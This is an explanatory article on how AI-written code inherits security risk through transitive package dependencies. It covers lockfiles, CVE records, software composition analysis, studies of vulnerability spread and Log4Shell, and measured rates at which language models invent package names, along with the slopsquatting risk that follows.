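# Transitive dependency risk in AI-generated code and function-level dependency auditing

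## Packages, dependency trees and vulnerability records

Transitive dependency risk is the risk that a program takes on from code its developers never chose. Most modern programs consist largely of other people's code. A developer who wants to encrypt a file or draw a chart normally installs a package, which is a bundle of code that somebody else maintains. That package usually relies on other packages, which rely on others in turn. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the total for a typical application at dozens to hundreds. A security flaw in any one of them can become a flaw in the application, even if the developer has never heard of the package.

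Language models now choose many of the packages that programs use. When a model writes code that loads a package, it also brings in everything that package needs. Function-level dependency auditing is one proposed way to handle the risk from these dependencies. The auditor examines which functions inside the packages a program can call, not only which packages it contains. Both the risk and the auditing method involve systems that are older than language models, and a single install command uses most of them.

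### From an install command to a dependency tree

Packages are stored in registries, which are public servers from which anyone can download them. JavaScript has npm, Python has PyPI and Java has Maven Central. Within a registry, a name and version number together uniquely identify a package, according to npm's *package.json* documentation. A package manager is a program that downloads packages from the registry and installs them. The usual one for JavaScript is also called npm.

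Suppose a developer building a web application runs `npm install package-a`. Package A uses package B, which uses package C, and C has a flaw that someone has already reported. The developer wanted A and doesn't know about B or C.

npm begins by looking up A in the registry. The command gives no version, so npm takes the one that A's maintainers have tagged "latest", or the newest compatible one if "latest" does not work with the developer's copy of Node.js, the software that runs the code. Say that this is version 2.1.0. The three numbers follow a convention, semantic versioning, which Yarn's *Versions of dependencies*, a documentation page for another JavaScript package manager, sets out. Maintainers raise the first number (major) for a change that breaks existing uses of the package, the middle number (minor) when they add something without breaking anything, and the last (patch) when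 they repair a fault. The convention is only as good as the maintainers' judgement. Someone can break a feature in a patch release without noticing.

npm then records the choice in the project's manifest, the file in which a project declares the packages it wants and the versions it will accept. In JavaScript this file is `package.json`, and after the command it contains:

```json
"dependencies": {
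  "package-a": "^2.1.0"
}
```

A caret before a version number turns it into a range. In an example from SurviveJS, a site of JavaScript guides, `^1.2.3` accepts 1.9.3 but not 2.0.0. A developer who wants exactly one version has to pin it, which in npm takes an extra option.

The manifest lists only A, which makes A a direct dependency, one that the project itself declares. B and C are transitive dependencies, which the project receives only because other packages need them. The resolver, the part of the package manager that selects versions, finds them by reading each package's manifest. A's manifest lists B with the range `^1.4.0`, so the resolver picks a version of B, reads its manifest, and finds C with the range `^3.0.0`. It has to find a version of every package that satisfies all the declared ranges, and where several would do, it normally takes a recent one. Here it picks B 1.4.2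 and C 3.2.5. The dependency tree consists of all these packages and the links between them.

If B needs version 1 of some package D while C needs version 2, npm installs both copies, one in the project's main package folder and the other in a private folder for the package that could not use the shared copy. An application can therefore contain both a safe and a flawed version of the same package. According to npm's documentation of the install command, the order in which someone requests two dependencies can also change the tree.

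Finally npm writes the whole outcome into a lockfile, `package-lock.json`. Cut down to the essentials, it now reads:

```json
"node_modules/package-a": {
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "dependencies": { "package-b": "^1.4.0" }
},
"node_modules/package-b": {
  "version": "1.4.2",
  "dependencies": { "package-c": "^3.0.0" }
},
"node_modules/package-c": {
  "version": "3.2.5"
}
```

All three packages appear here, each with one exact version. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, an entry also holds the address npm fetched the package from, a cryptographic hash of the downloaded file, and flags that mark, for example, packages that only developers need or that run a script during installation.

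The lockfile lets a colleague, or a server that builds the application next month, install the same tree. On a later `npm install`, npm compares the lockfile with the manifest. If the locked versions still fit the manifest's ranges, npm installs exactly those versions. If someone has changed a range so that they no longer fit, npm resolves the dependencies again and rewrites the lockfile. Locking can also delay security fixes. When C's maintainers publish a repaired version 3.2.6, B's range already allows it, but the application stays on 3.2.5 until somebody updates the lockfile. Without a lockfile, a fresh install would pick up the repair automatically, but it would pick up a harmful new release in the same way.

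npm also leaves `package-lock.json` out of published packages, and since version 12 it ignores an older file format that let maintainers ship a locked tree. The resolved tree therefore depends on the application and on the day the resolver built it. The maintainers of A may have tested it with C 3.1.0, while the application gets C 3.2.5. Nobody upstream has necessarily run this combination.

Some packages include scripts that run during installation, for example to compile part of the code. npm 12 blocks these scripts in dependencies and shows a warning, unless the developer has approved the package. By default, npm also submits the dependency tree to the registry during installation for an audit, which checks it against known vulnerabilities.

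### How a flaw becomes a record and a warning

That comparison needs a list of known flaws. Suppose a researcher finds that the function C uses to unpack archives has a flaw that lets a specially made archive overwrite files elsewhere on the server. The researcher reports the flaw, and it receives a CVE identifier, a public number of the form CVE-2026-12345 that everyone can use to refer to it.

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program, a voluntary international effort, authorises software suppliers, open-source foundations, security researchers, national response teams and other organisations to assign identifiers to vulnerabilities. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the organisation closest to the product, often its supplier, the first opportunity to assign one. If a flaw is already public and that organisation declines or doesn't respond within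 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the flaw is real and, if so, directs another organisation to assign the identifier. Whoever assigns it must publish a record within 72 hours of making the identifier public.

A record must name at least one product that the flaw affects or may affect, and give the flaw's type or cause. It should also list the fixed versions. Under the rules, a record needs finer detail, down to individual functions, only as far as people need it to tell one flaw from another. A valid record can therefore list C as vulnerable without identifying the function at fault, which makes function-level auditing harder.

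An advisory is a notice that tells users what to do about a vulnerability. Maintainers publish advisories, as do databases such as GitHub's advisory database and the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Automated tools rely on the range of affected versions. For package C, that range might be "3.0.0 or later, but earlier than 3.2.6", where 3.2.6 is the repaired version.

A and B get no identifiers of their own because, under the CVE Program's rules, all products made vulnerable by the same shared code have one identifier. Someone who looks up A, the only package in the manifest, may well find no vulnerability record.

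Software composition analysis (SCA) closes this gap by checking every package in the tree against the advisories. An SCA tool reads each entry's name and version from the lockfile, looks for advisories under that name, and tests whether the version falls in the affected range. It finds no advisory for A or B, but it finds one for C and raises a warning because 3.2.5 lies between 3.0.0 and 3.2.6. Many tools first turn the entry into a standard identifier such as `pkg:npm/package-c@3.2.5`. Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues (2026) describe how scanners match these identifiers against the databases in *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis*.

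The warning means only that an affected version of C is in the tree; the flawed code may never run. B may use C only to create archives, for example, and never call the faulty function that unpacks them. Matching by package scales very well, as Rasheed and colleagues note, but it produces many false alarms for this reason. Sometimes the package is not even installed, because npm can leave developers' tools out of an installation but keep them in the lockfile, where a scanner will find them. To learn whether the application can reach the faulty function, an analyst needs a call graph, which maps which functions may call which.

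A lockfile is of little use to outsiders, such as a hospital that buys the finished application, because they may never see the source files and each programming language has its own lockfiles. They can instead use a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, in a standard format such as SPDX or CycloneDX. An SCA tool can check an SBOM much as it checks a lockfile. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) lists the seven items that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration expects an SBOM to include at a minimum: the supplier, the component's name, its version, any other identifiers, its relationship to other components, the SBOM's author, and when the SBOM was created. An SBOM for the example would contain A, B and C and the links between them.

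Interest in SBOMs grew after a US executive order in May 2021 required them for software sold to federal agencies. It grew again that December after the discovery of Log4Shell, a critical flaw in the Java package Log4j, when many organisations could not tell which of their systems contained the package. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, now generates SBOMs from a project's manifests and lockfiles, so anything missing from those files can also be missing from the SBOM.

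### Mistakes, malice and neglect

C has a publicly known vulnerability that its maintainers introduced by mistake, and a fixed version exists. To exploit it, an attacker still has to get the faulty function to run on an archive the attacker made. SCA works well here because there is a record to match and usually a fixed version to upgrade to.

Unlike a vulnerable package, a malicious one is designed to do harm, such as stealing passwords or opening a back door. It can do this as soon as an installation script runs or a program loads it, without further action by an attacker. The CVE Program's rules forbid treating general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, but they allow an identifier for a legitimate product that someone has corrupted, such as the compression tool XZ Utils, into which an attacker planted a back door in 2024. A package that was harmful from its first release will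 normally have no CVE, so an SCA tool that relies on CVE records alone will not flag it.

An unmaintained package may contain no known flaw, and under the CVE Program's rules the end of support is not in itself a vulnerability. If someone later finds a flaw in an abandoned product, the flaw should still get a CVE identifier, but users may have no repaired version to install. A malicious stranger may also offer to take over a package that its owner no longer wants.

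The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit body, likewise lists known vulnerabilities, compromised packages and unmaintained software separately among the main risks of open-source software. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one risk can worsen another. For example, npm has a setting that skips any version younger than a chosen number of days, which gives the community time to notice a malicious release but can also delay a security fix. When a fix is delayed this way, according to npm's documentation, the automatic repair command keeps the vulnerable version, prints a warning and ends with an error.

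### Where language models come in

A code-generating model writes import statements, which load packages into a program, and manifests, with or without version numbers. It also suggests install commands for the developer to run. A coding agent, a language model that edits a project and runs commands itself, can also install the packages, so A, B and C may be on the machine before anyone has looked at the change.

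Agents now do this on a large scale. According to GitHub, more than 40% of the pull requests on its platform in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft*, 2026). A pull request is a proposed change to a project that other people can review before accepting, so the figure counts proposals rather than lines of code. A draft may also change considerably before it is accepted.

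Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a model was given a task that required the Python package cryptography. It wrote plausible, working code and noted next to the import that the version should be 41.0.3. That version exists on PyPI and installs without an error, but it has seven known CVEs. A developer choosing a version can check its release notes and advisories, but a model working from memory has only its training data. SCA would catch the problem, but only after the version is in the project. npm's automatic audit shortens this delay for JavaScript if the person or agent running the command reads the result and acts on it.

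## How vulnerabilities spread through transitive dependencies

Researchers check whole registries the same way an SCA tool checks one project. A project is exposed at package level if its resolved dependency tree contains a package version within an advisory's affected range. The exposure is inherited if that package is a transitive dependency, as package C is for the web application that installs A. This test ignores whether the project ever runs the flawed code, so package-level counts are overestimates, as *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (2023) notes.

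### Which tree, and on which day

Whether a project is exposed can depend on its package manager. Suppose C 3.2.5 has a vulnerability that 3.2.6 fixes, and one package in the tree pins 3.2.5 while another requires 3.2.6. npm installs both versions, so the project is exposed. Maven, a package manager for Java, keeps only one version of each package. According to *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023), it searches the tree level by level, starting from the project, and keeps the first version it finds. A Java project with these two requirements is therefore exposed only if Maven reaches the request for 3.2.5 first.

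A flawed testing library is present on a developer's machine but not in the finished product, so anyone counting exposure has to specify which dependency tree they mean. Maven gives each dependency one of six scopes, which define when the project needs it. Only compile and runtime dependencies are passed on to other projects. Other projects therefore don't inherit a project's test libraries, and they don't inherit dependencies it marks as optional either. Excluding test tools makes sense when assessing a product, but the server that builds the product may still run them.

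A project's exposure can also change while its manifest stays the same. Without a lockfile, two installs can bring in different versions of a transitive dependency. Even with a lockfile, a project can become exposed when someone publishes an advisory about a version it already contains.

Researchers who study manifests can check either every version a range permits or only the one the resolver would pick, and the results differ widely. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* examined the ranges that Java packages declare for libraries with known flaws. Of all the versions in those ranges, 53.61% were vulnerable. But Maven usually picks the newest version in a range, and only 10.06% of those were vulnerable.

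### How large the trees are

The more packages a project inherits, the more chances it has of inheriting a flaw. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, measured the size of the inheritance for 500 popular projects, 50 from each of ten package ecosystems. Arafat read the direct dependencies from each manifest, used the ecosystem's own tools to resolve the full tree, and computed an amplification factor:

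amplification = transitive dependencies ÷ max(direct dependencies, 1)

The maximum prevents division by zero when a project has no direct dependencies. A factor of 4 means the project has four transitive packages for every direct one.

| Ecosystem | Median | Mean | Projects with a factor of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven (Java) | 4.00 | 24.70 | 28% |
| Pub (Dart) | 2.14 | 2.61 | 0% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 2.00 | 4.32 | 14% |
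| Go Modules (Go) | 1.67 | 4.48 | 6% |
| PyPI (Python) | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0.96 | 4.32 | 12% |
| Packagist (PHP) | 0.92 | 1.24 | 0% |
| Cargo (Rust) | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0% |
| NuGet (.NET) | 0.67 | 2.32 | 4% |
| CocoaPods (Apple platforms) | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0% |

Most of the medians are well below the means because a few projects have very large dependency trees. The highest factor in the Maven sample was 198.5. With only 50 projects per ecosystem, such outliers also make the means imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Maven's mean is 11.8 to 40.9.

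The comparison between Maven and npm is weaker than it looks because Arafat counted development dependencies for npm but only compile and runtime dependencies for Maven. The npm projects averaged 30.9 direct dependencies, against 5.4 for Maven, and a higher direct count tends to lower the ratio because it is the denominator. The dependency trees hardly differed in total size, at 83.7 packages for npm and 80.3 for Maven. The sample also consists of popular packages that other projects build on. Complete applications combine many such packages and may well have larger trees.

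A better-supported difference is that Python developers can more easily foresee the size of their dependency tree than Java developers can. The rank correlation between the number of direct dependencies and the number of transitive ones is 0.91 for Python. For Maven it is 0.20, which is not statistically significant. In one Java example from Arafat, eight declared packages become 127, and a single web framework package brings in 47 of them. Arafat's explanation is that Java developers favour large frameworks, while Python's extensive standard library makes many outside packages unnecessary. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

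*The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025) checked about 4 million releases of Java packages for known vulnerabilities, which Arafat did not do. Only about 1% of the releases had a vulnerability of their own, but about 46.8% inherited one from a dependency.

### How few flaws cause most of the exposure

In *Original Sin of npm*, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on npm. They drew 1.5 million names at random from the 3.9 million packages on npm in September 2023 and removed about 400,000 that were no longer available or were only stubs left behind by deprecated or malicious packages. For each of the remaining 1,077,946 packages, they took the default version, obtained its dependency tree from Google's deps.dev service, and looked up the packages and versions in two vulnerability databases. They found that 21.6% of the packages had at least one known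 vulnerability in their trees. The share is about a third among packages with dependencies, because 38.7% of the sample had none.

These trees contained 2,150,104 instances of about 1,500 CVEs. Seven CVEs accounted for a quarter of the instances, and 23 accounted for half. The most frequent, CVE-2023-44270, occurred 179,098 times but in the trees of only 24,882 packages, or about seven times per affected tree. The number of instances is therefore a poor guide to the number of exposed projects.

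Robinson and colleagues calculated that eliminating the 20 most frequent CVEs would remove 47% of the vulnerability instances but leave only 16% of the exposed packages free of known vulnerabilities, because most exposed dependency trees contain other flaws as well. Eliminating the top 200 would clear 74% of the packages.

The study gives less information about how deep in the tree the flaws sit. Robinson and colleagues counted the packages at each level of the trees that contain CVE-2023-44270 and found the most at levels four to six. These counts show the shape of the affected trees, which average 812 dependencies, but not where the flawed package sits within them.

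### Why a small package can reach so many projects

A vulnerability in a package reaches every project with that package in its dependency tree, however small the package is. Suppose 50 packages use package C directly, and 200 projects use each of those 50. A flaw in C can then reach 10,000 projects, or fewer if some projects use more than one of the 50, although only the maintainers of those 50 packages chose C. A small utility can easily become this widely used if it does a job that many kinds of packages need.

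Niu, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability*, calculated the reach of individual dependency links in Bioconductor, a collection of 2,030 software packages for biology. When they removed rtracklayer's dependency on GenomicAlignments, 442 packages could no longer meet their requirements. More than 221,000 dependency chains ran through that one link. The study modelled failed installations rather than security flaws, but packages would inherit a vulnerability along the same chains. Because there are so many chains, replacing one package often leaves other routes through which the vulnerability can spread.

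Java packages show the same concentration. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) linked 832 CVEs in Maven packages to the projects that depended on the vulnerable versions. The median CVE reached nine projects, while the most widespread reached 4,386. The top 10% of CVEs accounted for 72.1% of total exposure. Severity ratings were a poor guide to reach, as the median critical flaw reached six projects and the median low-severity flaw reached 14. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* found that packages with many dependents were not necessarily less vulnerable than others.

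### Log4Shell

Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the Java logging package Log4j, reached most affected packages through transitive dependencies. An attacker who got a program to log a specially written message could make Log4j fetch and run the attacker's code.

On 16 December 2021, almost 36,000 Java packages depended on the affected Log4j code, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That was about 8% of Maven Central. Google (2021) found the flaw more than one level down the dependency chain in more than 80% of the affected packages, and five levels down in a majority. Nearly 5,000 packages had already updated or dropped Log4j. Many of the other 30,000 or so needed another package to update first and were probably stuck.

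Google later lowered its count of affected packages. The original count included every package that depended on either log4j-core or log4j-api, because the original CVE covered both. The revised count included only packages that depended on log4j-core. A package-level count of exposure can therefore be no more precise than the advisory it is based on.

Estimates of how quickly Java projects recovered also depend on which packages a study counts. *Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats* (2025) found that 72.67% of packages using log4j-core moved to the repaired version 2.17.0 within three months, and 95.07% within a year. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* counted libraries at every depth of the dependency tree and found that the exposed share took 308 days to fall to 50%. The results are compatible because exposure fell fastest among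 direct dependents, whose maintainers could see Log4j in their own manifests.

Fifteen months after the log4j-core flaw became public, maintainers were still publishing new library versions that contained it, and 94% of these versions inherited it through another package. Applications were also slow to update. Of the 973 popular Java projects on GitHub with log4j-core in their dependency trees, 392 still had a vulnerable version.

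*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites a measurement study that observed exploitation of Log4Shell from 2021 to 2025. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* reports, based on Maven Central download data, that developers were still downloading vulnerable versions of Log4j in 2025. Sonatype sells tools for managing such risks, but it also runs Maven Central, so it has direct access to the data.

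### How a fix travels through the tree

Updating the lockfile is enough to bring in C 3.2.6, because B's range allows it. Often the fix takes more steps to reach the application. Suppose C's maintainers fix the flaw only in C 4.0.0, which also changes how other packages must call it. B's range excludes 4.0.0, so B's maintainers have to adapt their code, change the range and publish B 1.5.0. If A pins B 1.4.2, A's maintainers have to publish a new version too. Only then can the application's developers update A and receive the fix. Any of these maintainers can delay the fix for everyone who depends on their package.

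This chain of releases is normal in Java. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* found that 99.21% of the version requirements on Maven Central name a single preferred version, often because maintainers fear that an update will break something. It also found that, among the dependency paths a fix had failed to reach, direct dependents of the vulnerable package held up the fix on 35.24%, and packages further along, at all depths combined, held it up on 36.72%. Maintainers of direct dependents therefore matter most, since one update from them can let the fix reach many other packages.

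npm packages commonly use ranges, which should help, yet a fifth of the packages in Robinson and colleagues' sample were exposed. A shortage of fixes does not explain this. For 83.1% of the vulnerabilities, a fix existed before the vulnerability appeared in a public database. Robinson and colleagues blame slow adoption, although they did not measure how quickly individual projects updated.

Hasan and colleagues measured how long Maven projects took to adopt fixes. In the 1,677 cases where they could date the adoption, 85.3% of projects adopted the fix after the vulnerability appeared in the National Vulnerability Database, and half of these took more than 88 days after it appeared there. Only 7% of a sample of the related pull requests and issues mentioned the vulnerability, which suggests that most projects adopted the fix through routine maintenance. The true delays are probably longer,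 because the dated cases make up only 3.8% of the exposures and exclude every project that never updated.

Automation may shorten the wait. Dependabot, a GitHub tool, can open a pull request whenever a new version of a dependency appears. Projects that had set up Dependabot updates adopted a fixed release after a median of 10.4 days, against 110.6 days for projects without it. Hasan and colleagues compared existing projects, so the gap may exist because better-maintained projects are more likely to use the tool. A waiting period like npm's, meant to keep out malicious releases, slows these updates somewhat. The developers of Dependabot and several package managers added such periods in 2025 and 2026, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026).

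An application's developers do not have to wait for B and A. They can force a version of C with an override, which in npm is an entry in the application's own manifest:

```json
"overrides": {
  "package-c": "4.0.0"
}
```

npm then installs C 4.0.0 even though B's range forbids it. This removes the exposure at once, but B's code was written for version 3 and may fail, perhaps only when a user reaches the function that changed. A forced upgrade with `npm audit fix --force` carries a similar risk, because it can move a direct dependency such as A to a new major version. Tests can catch such failures only in the parts of the application that they cover.

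Overrides are also hard to get right. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* examined 295,951 Java manifests that overrode the version of a library with known vulnerabilities. Although 87% of them avoided at least one CVE, only 14% avoided all of them, and many replaced one vulnerable version with another. In Maven, an override works only for the project that declares it, so other projects that depend on that project still receive the old version.

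The study also tested a more lasting remedy, a tool called Ranger that replaces single-version dependency requirements with version ranges. Each range includes only versions that appear compatible and have no more known vulnerabilities than the current one. In a simulation of Log4Shell, applying Ranger up to ten levels deep removed the flaw from 90.32% of 11,822 affected library versions, compared with about 46% when it was applied only to direct dependents. These figures assume that maintainers would accept the suggested ranges, which the simulation could not test.

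### The dependencies of AI projects

Software for building and running language models also has dependencies. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) examined 52 repositories containing the published code of language models. Of the 33 that had a file listing their dependencies, 25 allowed at least one package version with a known vulnerability. The repository for StarCoder, a model that writes code, pinned vulnerable versions of tqdm and transformers.

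Liu and colleagues found that 19.8% of exact pins specified a vulnerable version, while 28.5% of ranges permitted at least one. This does not show that pinning is safer, because they counted a range as vulnerable even where a fresh installation would pick a safe version. Their figures are probably too low in another respect, because they checked only the packages that a repository imports or declares and missed any vulnerabilities inherited through transitive dependencies.

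Liu and colleagues found 890 vulnerabilities in the packages these projects use, 632 of them in TensorFlow, Django and Ansible. The median vulnerability was disclosed 56.2 months after the first affected release, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general.

Only nine of the 52 repositories had merged a pull request to address a vulnerability. Updates made for this reason came a median of 11 days after the fixed version was released. Popular projects had far more of these pull requests than others. Some of the remaining repositories may exist mainly to accompany a research paper, so their maintainers would have little reason to update them. Anyone who installs the code years later from exact version pins still gets the old versions.

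## Package names that models invent or favour

A language model can write code that depends on a package nobody has ever published. In an example from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote JavaScript that loads `@opentelemetry/auto` and `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`. Only the second package exists on npm, though a reader could hardly tell from the names. This mistake merely causes an error, because only the owners of the `@opentelemetry` prefix can publish under it, but most package names have no such protection.

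### What counts as an invented package

Package hallucination occurs when a model refers to a package that does not exist in the registry its code relies on. *PackMonitor* (2026) also counts names that exist only in another language's registry. A model can invent packages even when it knows something about the subject. In an example from *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was asked for Python packages that work with a weather centre's tools and named both real and non-existent ones.

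A typing error differs from an invented name because the person who makes it knows the right name and misses a key. Attackers have long registered common misspellings to catch people who mistype, a practice called typosquatting. A model that invents a name will often give the same name again when someone repeats the prompt. Many invented names are one character away from a real one, so the two errors can produce the same string.

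Correct Python code can also look wrong, because the name a program imports may differ from the package's name. For example, `import bs4` correctly loads the package beautifulsoup4, but `pip install bs4` requests a different package. That package is a dummy that the maintainers of beautifulsoup4 keep so that nobody else can take the name, according to *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019). Modules such as `os` and `json` come with Python and appear in no registry. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that counting such modules as inventions raised the measured rate of invented packages for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points.

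A real package is not a hallucination, even if it does not suit the task or the model invents its version number. Private packages are harder to classify. A model may suggest the name of a company's internal package, either from leaked code or by chance, and the name would appear invented to anyone who looked for it on PyPI.

### How a wrong name becomes a risk

Installing a package under an invented name fails with an error until somebody registers that name. After that, the same command installs whatever that person uploaded, along with its transitive dependencies. Anyone with an email address can register a package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. A malicious package may do harm during installation.

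Slopsquatting means registering a malicious package under a name that models tend to invent. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), a first-hand account, Seth Larson suggested the word in April 2025 during a conversation about registry logs. These logs record requests for packages that do not exist, so they show which invented names people try to install. They could help a registry block those names or an attacker choose among them.

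The same account describes how an attacker might get a company's developers to install a malicious package by publicly registering an invented name that happens to match one of the company's private packages. Depending on their settings, some package managers install the public package if it has a higher version number. The attack remains speculative, as the account gives no documented case.

### The 2024 baseline

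Preparing such an attack requires knowing which names models will invent. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, found that many are predictable. They took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%.

In the first large study of package names invented by models, Spracklen and colleagues gave 16 models coding questions in Python and JavaScript. Some questions came from Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages. The 576,000 resulting code samples led to 2.23 million package references, which the researchers compared with lists of the names on PyPI and npm in January 2024. On average, 5.2% of the references from commercial models were to packages that did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.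 OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. The models invented 205,474 different names, and 81% of these names each came from only one model.

Only 7% of the outputs contained an install command, so Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the task. Their rates therefore depend more on these answers than on the code itself.

### Five models in 2026

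Churilov reused the prompts in April 2026 with five newer models from four companies and collected 199,840 responses. The fourth version of the study, from November 2026, replaces all earlier figures because Churilov rechecked the package names, this time against the live registries.

Churilov queried the registry for each name in two independent ways and repeated both queries at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if all four queries failed to find it. If a package did exist, Churilov compared its creation date with when the model had named it, to check whether the model had invented the name and somebody had since registered it.

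The earlier versions overcounted invented names because they relied on package lists from 2025, which lacked packages published between then and the experiment. They also counted as invented the import names of real packages and strings that no registry would accept as a name. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the new check reduced invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions that Churilov removed, 189 were import names. The rates of all five models fell by about a fifth.

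| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of generations with an invented name | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

All five rates per mention lie between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the commercial average of 5.2% in the 2024 study, but the comparison is rough. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, without follow-up questions, and a list of suggestions may well contain more doubtful names than working code. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so they may also have been in the newer models' training data.

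Churilov concludes that the gap between open and commercial models has closed among leading models, but bases this on a single open model, DeepSeek V3.2. Also unlike in 2024, every model now invents package names more often in Python than in JavaScript, by 2.34 to 3.47 percentage points. Some of that difference may be measurement error, because Churilov's table covers only about 1,157 common import names. A correct import of a rarer package can therefore count as an invention, and this problem mainly affects Python.

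### Rates per mention and per generation

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per generation. This can happen because the two rates count errors differently. If a response names ten packages and one is invented, only a tenth of its mentions are wrong, but the whole response counts as a generation with an invented name. Refusals widen the difference. Churilov counts a response as a refusal if the model declined or returned no usable code. A refusal names no packages, so it doesn't change the rate per mention, but it still counts towards the total number of generations.

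Comparing GPT-5.4-mini with Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the effect. The figures marked "about" follow from the published rates.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Generations | 39,969 | 39,969 |
| Generations without refusals | about 39,460 | about 27,370 |
| Package mentions | about 30,200 | about 19,600 |
| Invented mentions | 1,098 | 982 |
| Generations with an invented name | about 935 | about 860 |
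| Rate per mention | 3.63% | 5.02% |
| Rate per generation | 2.34% | 2.15% |
| Rate per generation, without refusals | about 2.4% | about 3.1% |

Excluding refusals, GPT-5.4-mini again has the higher rate. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because the prompts it refused may have been unusually easy or hard. Churilov also ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, which may have affected how often it refused and how often it invented package names.

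The rate per mention is useful for estimating how many of the packages in a generated manifest are missing. The rate per generation gives the chance that a single request will produce at least one invented name, provided refusals are about as common as in the experiment.

### Shared names and later registrations

The five models together invented 2,282 different names, including 104 that all five invented. The shared names account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%, so blocking these 104 names could prevent a large share of the failures. Of the shared names, 54 are one character away from a registered package.

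Shared names are especially useful to an attacker because a single package could reach users of several companies' models. An attacker can't register all of them, though, because four use a prefix that the Ember project owns on npm, and PyPI prohibits some names. Churilov suggests that models may learn the same wrong names from tutorials that call a package by an informal name, but did not test this.

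By 7 November 2026, about six months after the experiment, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%. One of these packages carried malware, which npm removed. Two others were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22. Some may be harmless, since researchers and defenders also reserve names to keep attackers from using them.

Churilov had accidentally published the list of shared names at the end of April, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts registrations. People registered one of the 104 shared names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. The test could have detected only a rise from 1% to roughly 10.5% or more.

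The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. Thirteen of these were on npm, which had already replaced the packages with placeholders. These 13 names show that a model can keep recommending a name after the registry has removed the malicious package behind it, though they are not hallucinations in the strict sense because the placeholders existed when the models ran.

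### Small models and names that already exist

Smaller models, which developers can run on their own computers, invent names more often. Djire and colleagues asked eight open models with between one and eight billion parameters to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks in four programming languages. With ordinary settings, the share of invented names ranged from 16.1% for Mistral-7B to 47.9% for Qwen-1.5B, even after excluding standard-library modules. In each of the three model families tested in two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate.

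Some wrong names pass a registry lookup because a package already exists under them. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a checker that looks up each name on PyPI and, if the package exists, judges whether it looks genuine. They tested it on 300 Python requests, 105 of them written to provoke mistakes, using Llama-3.1-8B with a larger Llama model as a fallback. Of the 179 package references the checker flagged, 90 were to packages that existed on PyPI and the rest were to names missing from it.

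Many of the 90 are probably not inventions. `pil` accounts for 36 of them, and `PIL` is the correct import name of the image package Pillow. Five other names, including `faiss` and `skimage`, are also the import names of well-known projects, and together the six account for 54 of the 90. Even if the import line is right, a developer whose program stops because the module `PIL` is missing may type `pip install pil` and get a different package from the one the code needs.

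Raj and Sahu did not inspect every flagged package, and some may be legitimate. Their second check relies mostly on the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub. PyPI does not normally show the number of maintainers, and a new package may have no GitHub link yet. An attacker could also add a convincing link, but Raj and Sahu did not test this.

### A few favourite libraries

A model can avoid inventing names by using only familiar packages. Spracklen and colleagues found that models that recommended fewer different packages tended to hallucinate less. But relying on familiar packages can also lead a model to choose a popular one when another would fit better, or when the task needs none.

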